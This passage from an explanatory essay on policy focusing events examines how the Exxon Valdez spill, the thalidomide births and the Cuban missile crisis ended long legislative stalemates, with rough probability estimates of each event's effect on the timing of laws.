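# Focusing events that ended long periods of inaction on technological hazards

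## What a focusing event is and how to measure the delay it ends

A focusing event is a sudden, harmful or alarming event that draws public and official attention to a problem, often one that specialists have known about for years. Political scientists use the term to explain why a government may leave a hazard alone for a decade or more and then legislate within months. Oil spills, nuclear accidents, earthquakes and hurricanes are the usual examples. John Kingdon, a political scientist who studied how issues reach the United States Congress, coined the term in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) gave it the narrower meaning that most research on disasters and policy now uses.

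In the everyday version of the idea, a disaster happens and a law follows. *The Oil Pollution Act of 1990*, a journal article on American environmental law, gives three examples: the discovery of contamination at Love Canal prompted the Superfund law, the Bhopal disaster in India led to a law on emergency planning, and the wreck of the tanker Exxon Valdez brought about the Oil Pollution Act. Such lists include only disasters that were followed by laws, and they don't show that the laws wouldn't have passed a little later anyway.

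### Birkland's definition

Researchers can use Birkland's definition to identify focusing events before looking at what followed them. An event qualifies if it is sudden and relatively rare, if it does harm or reveals "the possibility of future harms", if the harm falls or could fall on a particular place or "community of interest", and if policymakers and the public learn of it "virtually simultaneously". Birkland used the definition again in a 1998 article in the *Journal of Public Policy*, and DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) reproduce it in *During Disaster*, a study of whether COVID-19 fits the definition.

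Suddenness matters because nobody can prepare for the event politically. Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, excludes protest rallies because the people who plan them can gain an advantage by doing so. Suddenness also separates an event from what Kingdon called an indicator, a figure such as the unemployment rate that officials can watch as it changes. Rarity affects how much people learn. Where accidents are frequent, specialists have seen similar ones before and learn little from another.

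Because the definition includes possible harm, it covers near misses, events that show how a catastrophe could happen without causing one. The condition about place or community reflects how people react to harm that arrives all at once. Kingdon's example was the airliner crash. Flying is statistically safer than driving, but a crash kills many people in one place at one moment, while road deaths are spread across many places and times. If the public hears the news when officials do, the industry or agency responsible has no time to settle on its own account of what happened before the news is public.

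Some very large shocks fall outside the definition. DeLeo and colleagues found that COVID-19 profoundly affected what Congress and the American press discussed, but experts had expected a pandemic, it unfolded over months, and it had no particular location. They concede that the boundary is unclear, because indicators can accumulate so fast, as in the 2014 Ebola epidemic, that politicians react much as they would to an accident.

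Strictly, Birkland defined a *potential* focusing event. How much attention an event gets, and what people do with it, becomes clear only afterwards, and in his own work he looked for effects in the following two years. The word "potential" prevents a circular argument. If only the disasters that changed the law counted as focusing events, it would be true by definition that focusing events change the law, and the many disasters that changed nothing would be left out.

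Researchers who study the dangers of artificial intelligence use a related term, "warning shot", usually for an event short of catastrophe that makes extreme future risks seem real. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a reference page on the history of other technologies, quotes a stricter definition under which a warning shot must itself be a global catastrophe. An oil spill can be a focusing event by drawing attention to oil spills, but an event counts as a warning shot only if it raises concern about a larger harm that has not yet happened.

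### Kingdon's three streams

Kingdon interviewed people who worked on health care and transport policy in Washington, and came to think that three kinds of activity run side by side there, largely independently. In the problem stream, conditions compete for officials' attention. In the policy stream, specialists draft and revise proposals, often for years and often with no prospect of adoption. The politics stream consists of the party balance, the preferences of interest groups and what elected officials take the national mood to be. A policy window opens when a problem, a workable proposal and a favourable political climate briefly coincide. Advocates with a favourite proposal, whom Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs, wait for that moment and attach their proposal to whatever problem has just become urgent.

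Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out that problems do not attract attention simply because they are important, and that policymakers do not choose solutions simply because they are the most effective. In their account, people with power use a mixture of facts and emotional appeals to push some issues forward at the expense of others. A well-documented hazard can therefore go unaddressed, but a disaster can push it past competing issues. Kingdon wrote that a crisis can "simply bowl over everything standing in the way".

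Yet he thought disasters had little effect on their own. In his view, an event matters when it confirms a vague worry that people already had, seems to be an early sign of something worse, or comes so soon after a similar event that nobody can dismiss it as a fluke. When he interviewed transport specialists, they mentioned aviation accidents only in 1979, after a mid-air collision over San Diego in late 1978 and the crash of a DC-10 in Chicago the next year. Most of the remedies also exist before the event.

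Birkland argues in *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era* that the attacks of 11 September 2001 gave specialists little new information about the risk of terrorism but greatly changed the public's perception of it. Congress then passed the USA Patriot Act before any commission had investigated the attacks. It could act quickly because the political right had wanted many of the Act's provisions for years. These provisions were a ready solution, meaning a bill, treaty draft or technical substitute that already exists when the event happens.

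The same case led Birkland to doubt part of his theory, the assumption that a disaster clarifies a problem by showing what went wrong and so narrows the choice of remedies. By 2019 he thought this "rather mechanistic". After September 11 the discussion of aviation security widened beyond passenger screening and cockpit doors, the two weaknesses the hijackers had used, to nearly every security proposal already in circulation. Political scientists call this condition ambiguity, and the streams framework exists to deal with it. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe ambiguity as having more than one way of thinking about the same problem. An event may therefore speed up a law without making it a good fit for the hazard.

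Policy windows also close quickly. Anthony Downs described in 1972 how a period of "alarmed discovery" gives way to fading interest once people see what a solution would cost. Both sides in a dispute know this, so advocates of change hurry while their opponents try to delay. Many events attract attention but never lead to a law, so it helps to distinguish the two. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) treats policy adoption as a separate success, which comes only when policymakers choose one idea over its competitors and formally adopt it.

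### The two delays in the case of the Exxon Valdez

Two intervals place a focusing event in the history of a hazard. The delay before the event runs from a credible public warning to the event, and the delay after it runs from the event to the first binding measure aimed at the hazard. Measuring these delays takes judgment, as the best-known American case shows.

The Exxon Valdez was carrying 53 million gallons of oil when it struck a reef off Alaska on 24 March 1989. According to NOAA, the US ocean and weather agency, about 10.9 million gallons of crude oil escaped within six hours and eventually reached more than 1,100 miles of coast. It was then the largest spill in US waters.

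The delay that the Exxon Valdez spill ended could be measured from 18 March 1967, when the Torrey Canyon spilled 29 million gallons of oil that fouled the coasts of Britain and France. That would make the delay 22 years. But Congress did respond to the spills of the 1960s. Walter B. Jones, who chaired the House committee in charge of the subject, recounts the history in *Oil Spill Compensation and Liability Legislation* (1989). A 1970 law made spillers pay for cleanup up to a limit, at most $14 million for a ship, and created a federal fund for the rest. The fund never reached its intended $35 million, and in June 1989 it held $7.3 million. The Exxon Valdez cleanup eventually cost more than $2 billion.

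The delay is better measured from 3 July 1975, when Congress received a study by the Attorney General and a bill for a single national system of liability and compensation. That was a little under fourteen years before the spill, the figure most accounts use. The House and Senate could not agree on pre-emption, that is, whether federal law should override the states' own liability laws and cleanup funds. Jones and his colleagues wanted one uniform system, but the Senate's 1986 bill left state law untouched. The delay was not due to lack of interest. Jones's committee approved a bill in every Congress from 1975 onwards, and the full House passed one in five of them, including by 322 votes to 59 in 1977 and 288 to 11 in 1980. The Senate passed its own versions in 1978 and 1986.

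Other events also delayed the oil bill. In 1980 the contamination at Love Canal drew attention to hazardous waste, and the House attached its oil provisions to the waste bill, hoping to pass them faster. Negotiators dropped them at the end, and the waste law took the nickname "Superfund" from the oil bill. The response to Love Canal had used up an opportunity to legislate on oil. The Reagan administration then opposed the oil bill from 1981 until it reversed its position in May 1984.

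After the spill, Jones wrote, the discussion moved from "Oil spills can happen" to "Look at what happened in Alaska." Birkland found this change in the records of congressional hearings, where environmental groups testified more often and named particular spills, while oil company representatives appeared less often and spoke of spills in general. The location helped the environmentalists because television could show oiled birds and sea mammals in a place that Americans thought of as untouched wilderness. Birkland doubts that the same spill in an industrial harbour would have caused such a shock.

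Even so, the dispute over state liability laws continued after the spill. In June 1989, three months later, Jones's committee voted 26 to 16 to continue overriding those laws. According to NOAA's *30 Years Ago*, a timeline of the law's passage, the House passed its bill in November by 375 to 5, the Senate passed an amended version ten days later, and the House refused the changes. The two chambers agreed in the summer of 1990, with final votes of 99 to 0 in the Senate and 360 to 0 in the House. The Act let the states keep their own liability rules, so the House had given way on the issue that had blocked the law since the 1970s. President George H. W. Bush signed it on 18 August 1990. The delay after the event was 512 days, or just under 17 months.

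A law's protections arrive some time after it is signed. Environment Hawaii's *Congress Gets Tough On Spillers* estimated from the Act's deadlines that the first ship to sail under an approved emergency plan would probably do so in August 1993. The Act also required tankers to have double hulls, and according to E&E News' *30 years later, Exxon Valdez's legacy still gushes*, the world's fleet took 25 years to change over. Measuring the delay up to the signing makes cases comparable, but it also makes every response look faster than it was.

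### How long the law would have taken without the spill

The delay after an event shows how fast a government moved, but not how much the event sped it up, because that depends on what would have happened otherwise. Nobody can observe that for the 1989 spill, but a crude baseline indicates how unlikely the timing of the government's response would be if the spill had no effect.

The eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for estimating the chance of something that has not happened yet. If an event has failed to occur in *n* trials, and every possible value of its chance seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance that it occurs in the next trial is 1/(*n* + 2). Congress could have passed a comprehensive oil spill law in any of the 14 years from 1975 to 1989 but did not. If each year counts as a trial, the chance of a law passing in the next year is 1 in 16,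 or about 6 percent.

If the yearly chance of a law stays at 1 in 16, the chance that one passes within seventeen months (1.42 years) is 1 − (15/16)^1.42, or about 9 percent. Counting by Congress instead of by year gives a similar result. Seven Congresses had failed to pass the law, so the same rule gives the eighth a 1 in 9 chance, or about 11 percent.

The 9 percent is the chance of seeing a law so soon if the spill had made no difference. It is not the chance that the spill made no difference, which also depends on how likely one thought it beforehand that a large spill would lead Congress to act. For anyone who found that at all plausible, the result is fairly strong evidence that the spill did so. The same assumption gives a rough estimate of how long the law would otherwise have taken. At 1 in 16 per year, the wait from March 1989 would have had an even chance of lasting more than about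 eleven years, past the end of 1999. If each further year without a law lowers the estimated yearly chance, as Laplace's reasoning implies it should, the figure rises to fifteen years.

All of this assumes that the chance of a law passing is the same every year, regardless of who holds office and what negotiators have already settled. Jones's history gives reasons to think that the chance in 1989 was better than average. The administration had supported a law since 1984. In 1986 Congress had enacted a tax to finance the compensation fund, on condition that the rest of the legislation passed by a deadline, which by 1989 was 31 December 1990. Jones had introduced H.R. 1465, the bill that became the Act, on 16 March 1989, eight days before the Exxon Valdez ran aground.

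These facts are weaker evidence than they first seem. Congress had passed no law by the original deadline, 1 September 1987, and had then extended it. The bill of March 1989 was the latest in a series that had begun in 1975. The chance could also have been well below 1 in 16, since a dispute that had prevented a law through seven Congresses might have done so through several more. *In the Wake of the Exxon Valdez*, an analysis of the Act, calls a comprehensive law before the spill "an unlikely development" and the question of state law an insurmountable obstacle.

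If the yearly chance of a law without the spill had been 1 in 4, four times the baseline, the chance of one within 17 months would still have been only about 1 in 3. The yearly chance would have had to be about 39 percent for a law in that time to be more likely than not. Someone who took the funding deadline seriously might justify a figure that high, but Congress had already let one such deadline pass.

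Large spills also happened during the fourteen years of deadlock, so the 1 in 16 baseline describes a Congress that was already reacting to spills. This makes the Exxon Valdez look more unusual. The Argo Merchant lost an estimated 8.5 million gallons southeast of Nantucket starting in December 1976, the Amoco Cadiz lost 68 million off Brittany in 1978, and the Ixtoc I well in the Bay of Campeche leaked at least 125 million starting in June 1979. The Argo Merchant came closest to producing a law, since both chambers passed bills within two years, but the Senate passed its bill ten days before the session ended, which left no time to reconcile the two. All three accidents happened outside US waters, and two of the spills were far larger than the Exxon Valdez's, so size alone evidently did not determine whether Congress passed a law.

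NOAA's timeline lists ten further spills in or near US waters between the grounding of the Exxon Valdez and the signing of the bill. Three of them happened on 23 and 24 June 1989, in Rhode Island, the Delaware River and the Houston Ship Channel. The largest, from the tanker Mega Borg in the Gulf of Mexico, came in June 1990, before the bill was finished. DeLeo and colleagues report research suggesting that a single event seldom opens a policy window and that windows open as experience accumulates, much as Kingdon had thought. The 17 months therefore measure the response to one very large spill and to the smaller ones that kept it in the news.

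## Thalidomide and the 1962 drug law

Congress took 17 months to pass an oil spill law after the Exxon Valdez ran aground. It passed a drug law less than three months after the thalidomide disaster, although almost all the victims lived in other countries and the drug had never gone on sale in the United States. The West German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide, a sedative, in West Germany in 1957 as a sleeping pill, and it seemed so harmless that pharmacies sold it without a prescription (Warsh 2018). It also relieved nausea, so many women took it for morning sickness. If a woman took it early in pregnancy, it could stop her baby's arms and legs from forming properly, and it often damaged the heart as well.

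### Kefauver's bill before thalidomide

The 1962 law grew out of an inquiry into drug prices. Estes Kefauver, a Democratic senator from Tennessee, chaired a subcommittee on antitrust and monopoly, which began hearings on prescription drugs in December 1959. *Thalidomide*, a newsletter from Representative Morris Udall (1962) to his Arizona constituents, reported the subcommittee's finding that a steroid tablet for arthritis cost 1.6 cents to make and 29.8 cents to buy. Kefauver wanted to cut a drug patent's exclusivity from 17 years to three, after which the owner would have to license competitors for a fee. He also wanted manufacturers to prove that their drugs worked. The 1938 law then in force required them to show only that a drug was safe.

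The proposal about proof probably did not start with Kefauver. Theodore Ellenbogen, a government lawyer, drafted drug legislation for the department that included the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In an interview, the National Library of Medicine's *Theodore Ellenbogen* (1974), he recalled that officials had been considering such changes long before Kefauver proposed any, and that Kefauver put their ideas in his bill after they mentioned them at his hearings. The interviewer, the historian Richard McFadyen, suspected that the hearings had prompted the officials, but Ellenbogen firmly denied it. By 1962 both the department and the senator had drafted reforms, and Ellenbogen thought that Kefauver had done his best to keep the department's version from reaching Congress.

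In the early summer of 1962, Senate opponents of Kefauver's bill, most of them Republicans friendly to the drug industry, stripped out much of it at a meeting he did not know about. Morton Mintz, the Washington Post reporter whose work would soon revive the bill, recounts this in the journalism magazine Nieman Reports.

### Frances Kelsey and the sixty-day rule

In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company of Cincinnati applied to sell thalidomide in the United States. The FDA gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who had started work there on 1 August. She recalled in an oral history for the FDA that her supervisors had thought a sleeping pill would make an easy start.

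Under the 1938 law, a company could begin selling a new drug sixty days after it applied, unless the FDA objected. A reviewer who found the evidence incomplete had to write to the company within that time and list what was missing, and the company could then resubmit. Kelsey and her colleagues kept finding gaps for more than a year. The application contained reports from about thirty doctors, and Kelsey thought most of the reports were closer to testimonials than to scientific studies.

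Early in 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from Leslie Florence, a doctor whose patients had developed a painful tingling in their arms and feet after taking thalidomide for some time. Merrell's representative had seen the letter but had not mentioned it to her. Kelsey reasoned that a drug that could damage an adult's nerves within months might also harm a fetus, which could be exposed for up to nine months. She asked for evidence that it was safe in pregnancy. Merrell had studied its use only in late pregnancy and offered to print a warning on the label. The company was impatient because sedatives sold best at Christmas, and it was about to miss a second one.

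Kelsey did not foresee the deformities. She described her objections as theoretical and said that the news from Germany surprised her. Her objections also did not warn the public, because they stayed in correspondence and meetings between the agency, the company and the company's investigators.

### From the German withdrawal to the Washington Post

Doctors took years to trace the deformities to the drug. Before thalidomide went on sale, a Grünenthal employee brought samples home, and on Christmas Day 1956 his wife gave birth to a girl without ears, according to Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?*. Reports of babies with severe limb deformities appeared in Germany in 1960, according to Global Health NOW. The link was hard to see because a dose that deformed the fetus had no visible effect on the mother.

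According to Kelsey, a German researcher named Weicker asked American hospitals whether they had seen similar births, and only one centre, in Merrell's home city of Cincinnati, reported any. Weicker wrongly believed that thalidomide was on sale throughout the United States. He reasoned that if it were the cause, other American cities should have had cases too, so he discounted the Cincinnati reports.

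In November 1961 Widukind Lenz, a paediatrician in Hamburg, warned that thalidomide was probably causing birth defects, and Grünenthal withdrew the drug that month. Merrell informed the FDA on 30 November and wrote to some of the doctors who were testing the drug. It withdrew its American application on 8 March 1962. The FDA did not learn until April, after asking Merrell for a complete list, that more than 1,000 doctors had received the pills.

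Americans had access to ample information about the European disaster that spring. Helen Taussig, a well-known heart specialist at Johns Hopkins University, spent six weeks in Germany and came back with photographs and case histories. She showed them to Kelsey on 6 April, spoke to the American College of Physicians on 11 April, and testified before a House committee that was considering stronger drug laws. Mintz also writes that the foreign births became widely known in April. Yet senators were still weakening Kefauver's bill a few weeks before Mintz's story appeared.

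An aide to Kefauver then told the Post about Kelsey's resistance inside the FDA. Mintz interviewed her, and the paper ran his story on 15 July. Its opening, republished in Mintz (2018), credits a stubborn government physician with preventing the birth of "hundreds or indeed thousands of armless and legless children". On 1 August a Senate subcommittee led by Hubert Humphrey heard that Merrell had given doctors 2.5 million thalidomide pills, supposedly for experiments.

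On the same day, President Kennedy told reporters in *The President's News Conference* that thalidomide showed again how urgently the country needed better protection from harmful or worthless drugs. Two days later he sent draft amendments to the Senate Judiciary Committee with his *Letter to the Chairman, Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (1962). The House approved the final text on 4 October by 347 votes to 0, according to Voteview's record of House vote 226, and Kennedy signed it on 10 October. The law is usually called the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, after Kefauver and Representative Oren Harris of Arkansas.

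### The two delays

About two years and seven months passed between the opening of Kefauver's hearings and the Post's story. Kelsey remembered a longer fight over drug laws, of five or six years. The law was signed 87 days after the story. If the event is instead dated to 30 November 1961, when the FDA learned of the German withdrawal, the law followed 314 days later.

The later date fits Birkland's definition better, because most Americans had not yet heard of the disaster in November 1961. Even so, the fit is imperfect. Carpenter and Sin (2007), in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, a study of the 1938 drug law, class the thalidomide births with "slowly materializing epidemics" rather than with instantaneous disasters such as the Bhopal gas leak. For most Americans only the news was sudden, and an advocate of the bill had helped to time it. Protest rallies do not count as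 focusing events because advocates plan them, but Kefauver's office had not caused the births or sent out the pills.

People who followed the bill thought thalidomide was decisive. Udall told his voters in August that Kefauver had been "going nowhere" until then. *Medicine* (1962), Time's report on the signing, attributed the law's passage to national shock rather than to Kefauver's three-year inquiry. McFadyen writes in the introduction to the Ellenbogen interview that without thalidomide Congress would probably have enacted nothing.

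The rule applied to the oil spill law gives a similar answer here, but on much thinner evidence. Two full years had passed without a drug law, which implies a 1 in 4 chance of one passing in the next year and about a 7 percent chance in any 87-day period. The real chance of some law passing was probably higher. Kennedy's letter shows that the Judiciary Committee had already approved some improvements, so a weak bill might have passed anyway. There is stronger evidence that thalidomide made the law much tougher than the bill the Senate had been preparing.

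### Which problem the law addressed

The 1962 law is best known for requiring proof that drugs work. That rule would not have kept thalidomide off the market, because it was an effective sedative. The FDA had kept it off under the old law, which let the agency reject a drug if its maker had not shown that it was safe.

Other provisions addressed what had gone wrong more directly. Drugs were no longer approved automatically after sixty days, so an overworked reviewer could not let one through by missing a deadline. The FDA could order a dangerous drug off the market at once, whereas the old procedure had been long and required proof of danger. Companies had to report adverse reactions, such as the nerve damage Merrell had kept quiet about. Senator Jacob Javits of New York added a late amendment requiring doctors to obtain consent before giving patients an experimental drug, unless they judged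 this unfeasible or against the patient's interests. FDA inspectors had found that many women who took Merrell's pills did not know the drug was experimental, and that some of the doctors did not understand this either.

Companies also had to give the FDA evidence from animal tests before they tried a drug on people. Kelsey considered this the greatest change because until then a manufacturer could send out trial samples without telling the agency. The FDA put much of the detail into regulations in 1963. It had already proposed tighter rules on trials in August 1962, before the law passed, so it might have closed part of this gap without Congress.

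*Time* reported that the tests would include pregnant animals, but those tests might not have exposed thalidomide. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise*, a critique of animal testing from January 2026, points out that the drug does not cause birth defects in rats and mice, the usual laboratory animals. It does cause them in rabbits, so the result would have depended on the species. The critique also calls the drug laws of 1938 and 1962 "crisis-driven regulatory panic". That phrase suits the speed of the final votes better than the contents of the 1962 law, since officials had been working on proof of effectiveness for years.

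Kefauver's main purpose was to increase price competition, but Congress removed most of the provisions meant to do so, according to *Orphans in the Market*, a history of policy on drugs for rare diseases. *Time* expected that the law would not lower any prices and might raise some by a few cents. Congress was more selective in 1962 than it would be after September 11. Thalidomide was a reason to control what companies sold and tested, but not a new reason to shorten patents, and the industry fought hardest over prices.

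### Why a disaster abroad moved Congress

Thalidomide injured more than 10,000 children in 46 countries, according to Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA*. The FDA found about 17 in the United States. Ten of them had mothers who took pills from Merrell's trials, and the rest were exposed to thalidomide obtained overseas. Kelsey thought the count was incomplete because doctors had kept poor records, some parents did not want publicity, and nobody knew how many pregnancies had ended in miscarriage or stillbirth.

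The FDA had just stopped a drug that regulators in Europe had let through, and Kennedy said at his news conference that the United States had the best food and drug law in the world. The near miss could therefore have been used to argue against a new law. But the Post's account of Kelsey's review made the system look fragile, because it had depended on one new employee who put up with a year of pressure from the company. Time described the public's fear as a panic that "it might happen here".

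Udall reported that 1,248 doctors had received thalidomide pills and had given them to more than 15,000 women. In the summer of 1962 a pregnant woman who had taken an unlabelled sedative had reason to worry, and FDA inspectors were still visiting doctors to collect the remaining pills. Sherri Finkbine, who presented a children's television programme in Phoenix, had taken thalidomide that her husband bought in Europe. She travelled to Sweden for an abortion that August after an Arizona hospital would not go ahead with one. Her case put an American family at the centre of a story about German babies. Taussig had presented much stronger evidence in the spring, but it concerned children in another country and did not involve an American heroine or mother.

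### Elixir Sulfanilamide and the 1938 Act

Kelsey's power to refuse the drug came from an earlier disaster. In 1933 Senator Royal Copeland of New York introduced a bill to replace the weak food and drug law of 1906. According to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981), Congress had settled most of the arguments by 1937, but the bill had stalled. That autumn a company sold sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, dissolved in poisonous diethylene glycol, and the medicine killed 105 patients. The law did not require the company to test the medicine for toxicity before selling it (*Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act*, 1995).

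Scholars often use such episodes to explain regulation. In what Carpenter and Sin call the tragedy narrative, a dramatic event shows the public what an unregulated market can do, and angry voters push politicians to act. Carpenter and Sin trace this account back at least to Marver Bernstein and Anthony Downs, and describe it as an alternative to the theory that industries capture their regulators.

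The narrative leaves out how people used the deaths to argue for a particular law. In the 1937 case, much of that argument came from an official report. MDDUS's *Drugs that will take little lives*, an article from a British organisation that insures doctors, says the report included a photograph and a letter from a victim's mother, and presented the deaths as avoidable under a better law. Congress then redrafted the stalled bill. President Roosevelt signed it in June 1938, eight months after the first deaths and five years after the original bill.

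As with thalidomide and the 1962 law, the elixir disaster probably changed the contents of the 1938 law more than the odds of one passing. Cavers writes in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, a legislative history, that there was seldom reason to doubt that some new law would pass. The bill's supporters spent the years before its passage fighting to keep its essential provisions. Ellenbogen recalled that the section on new drugs, which made companies submit evidence of safety, came in "almost accidentally" because of the elixir. Twenty-two years later, Kelsey used that section to hold up thalidomide. The response to the elixir disaster therefore explains part of the gap between 17 American thalidomide victims and more than 10,000 elsewhere.

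### The slower British response

Thalidomide injured hundreds of children in Britain, where the government had no comparable power to keep a new drug off the market. The company that sold thalidomide there withdrew it in December 1961. In 1963 the government set up a Committee on Safety of Drugs, to which companies submitted new medicines voluntarily. Parliament made licensing compulsory with the Medicines Act, which received royal assent on 25 October 1968, nearly seven years after the withdrawal.

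The number of victims does not explain the difference in speed. American reformers had a bill before the Senate and could strengthen an agency that had reviewed drugs since 1938, while Britain had to design a new system. Britain's voluntary committee probably also made legislation less urgent. It examined drugs from 1964 with the industry's cooperation, so British patients went without any check for less than the seven years it took to introduce the first binding measure.

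### The dispute over the cost of the 1962 law

Most later criticism of the Kefauver-Harris Amendments concerns the requirement that companies prove a drug is effective, which thalidomide did least to justify. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman compared the number of new drugs before and after the law. According to Stanford University lecture notes that reproduce his counts, companies introduced an average of 42 new chemical entities (drugs based on a compound not previously sold) a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman concluded that the slowdown cost consumers substantially more than they gained from the law.

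McGuire, Nelson and Spavins published a reply, *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 1975. It is hard to establish whether the law caused the whole decline, because the law and the disaster arrived together, and thalidomide might have made companies and doctors more cautious under any law. Peltzman's counts are mixed evidence. New combinations of existing drugs had already dropped from 352 a year in the late 1950s to 239 a year in 1959–62, before the law could have had an effect. New chemical entities had not dropped by then, but they fell to 17 a year in 1963–66, which is harder to explain without the law. Research in Britain, where companies worked under lighter controls in the 1960s, also began to yield fewer new drugs. The fall there was smaller than in the United States, which suggests that the law caused part of the American decline.

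The law's supporters would also have expected fewer approvals, because the law was meant to keep worthless drugs off the market. The dispute is therefore about how many of the missing drugs would have helped patients, which counting approvals cannot settle.

There is less doubt that the law made drugs more expensive to develop. Grabowski and Vernon, in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, found that regulation was a major factor in the rising cost and risk of research, and that innovation had become concentrated in large multinational companies. An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, puts the cost of a new drug at $24 million by 1976, 10 to 20 times the cost in the early 1960s. More recently, the economist Mulligan estimated in *Peltzman Revisited* that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 brought unprecedented net benefits. His result shows how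 harmful delay can be in a pandemic, but it is less relevant to the approval of an ordinary sleeping pill.

These findings had little effect on policy at first. A 1977 essay in the Cato Institute's archive describes the "exceedingly chilly reception" policymakers gave such studies. One likely reason is that the patients thalidomide injured could be counted and photographed, whereas patients seldom know when they are going without a drug that no company developed.

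## The Cuban missile crisis, the hotline and the test ban treaty

Twelve days after President Kennedy signed the 1962 drug law, he announced on television that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. The crisis ended on 28 October, when the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove them. The two governments had come close to nuclear war without starting one, so the public saw no injured children or oiled birds. Yet within ten months the two governments had agreed on two measures that people had been proposing for years: a direct communications link between their capitals, the "hotline", and a treaty banning all nuclear tests except those underground.

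### The stalled test ban

On 28 February 1954 the United States set off a hydrogen bomb in the Pacific in a test called Castle Bravo. The testers expected a yield of 8 megatons, equal to 8 million tons of TNT, but got 15. Fallout, the radioactive debris from the explosion, spread for hundreds of miles. It reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, and probably helped to kill one of them. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified documents, includes a military study from that May, which found that such a bomb could make about 5,000 square miles hazardous to human life.

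That year the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, proposed a "standstill agreement" on testing. States without nuclear weapons gradually took up the idea, according to *Reframing the Cuban Missile Crisis in (Postcolonial) Time and Space* (2022), an essay on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva. The Bravo test fits Birkland's definition of a potential focusing event fairly well, and it won the test ban support worldwide. But the governments that were testing saw more reasons to continue. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain exploded 231 bombs in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958.

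The Soviet Union first proposed a test ban in May 1955, in a plan that also required closing all foreign military bases. Kimball and Boese, in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40*, call this a clear nonstarter for Washington, which had commitments in Europe. President Eisenhower was interested in a ban, but Lewis Strauss, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, and senior Pentagon officials thought testing kept the United States ahead.

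The Soviet Union announced in March 1958 that it would stop testing, and that summer scientists from both sides met in Geneva to work out whether anyone could test in secret. They concluded that a network of 170 monitoring posts would detect 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. Serious negotiations on a treaty opened in Geneva on 31 October, and the three powers suspended testing for nearly three years.

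The negotiators got stuck on underground tests. A small underground explosion can look like an earthquake on a seismograph, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. The Soviet government regarded inspectors as spies, with some reason, since Eisenhower hoped that inspection would open Soviet society to "qualified observers". Early in 1959 the Americans made the dispute worse by announcing new data indicating that far more earthquakes would be hard to tell apart from tests than the Geneva scientists had thought. The data were misleading because Air Force analysts had overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes. Their work was so secret that several years passed before anyone found the mistake.

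By the spring of 1960 the two sides had nearly agreed on a test ban. They still disagreed on the number of inspections and on how long to suspend small underground tests, but their leaders could have settled both at a summit in Paris in May. That chance was lost after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory on 1 May. Evidently a sudden event can close a policy window as well as open one. Khrushchev resumed testing on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over West Berlin, and the United States followed within weeks. In 1962 the four nuclear powers, which by then included France, carried out a record 178 tests.

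A ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water needed no inspectors, because governments could detect those tests from outside each other's territory. Eisenhower had proposed an atmospheric ban in April 1959, and Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had proposed another in September 1961. The Soviet government had rejected both and insisted on a ban on all tests.

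### The slow messages of October 1962

On 26 October 1962 Khrushchev wrote Kennedy a long private letter, which a messenger brought to the American embassy in Moscow at 4:43 in the afternoon. The embassy cabled a translation to Washington, which needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode it, according to Electrospaces (2012), a blog about secure communications. In the letter, Khrushchev describes the two of them pulling on the ends of a rope in which Kennedy had tied "the knot of war", until the knot was too tight for anyone to undo (*Department of State Telegram Transmitting Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy*, 1962). A second letter, with tougher terms, arrived before Kennedy had answered the first. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) describes Kennedy and his advisers making decisions based on guesses about what Moscow wanted.

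Meanwhile the armed forces were moving faster than the diplomats. Unredacted's *Document Friday* (2010) lists three incidents on 27 October. Soviet and Cuban troops shot down a U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot, Rudolf Anderson. Another U-2 flew into Soviet airspace, ran out of fuel and glided back to Alaska. Khrushchev told Kennedy the next day that Soviet forces could easily have taken it for a nuclear bomber. Hours after Anderson's death, the US Navy dropped small depth charges to force a Soviet submarine, which carried a nuclear torpedo, to the surface.

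Khrushchev accepted a settlement over the radio on 28 October because it was quicker than going through his embassy. Ambassador Dobrynin, who had been dealing privately with Robert Kennedy, told Moscow that his instructions had reached him an hour and a half after the broadcast because of a delay at the telegraph station (*Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the USA Dobrynin to USSR MFA*, 1962). President Kennedy answered the broadcast before he had the official text (*Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev*, 1962).

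The public knew that war was possible but not how close some of these incidents had come to starting one. It also didn't know how the crisis had ended, because Robert Kennedy had asked Dobrynin to keep secret an understanding about American missiles in Turkey. The near miss therefore affected a few dozen officials most deeply. After the Exxon Valdez spill and the thalidomide births, public alarm pushed legislators to finish bills they had neglected for years. In 1962, President Kennedy and Khrushchev had been frightened themselves and could open negotiations without waiting for outside pressure.

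### The hotline

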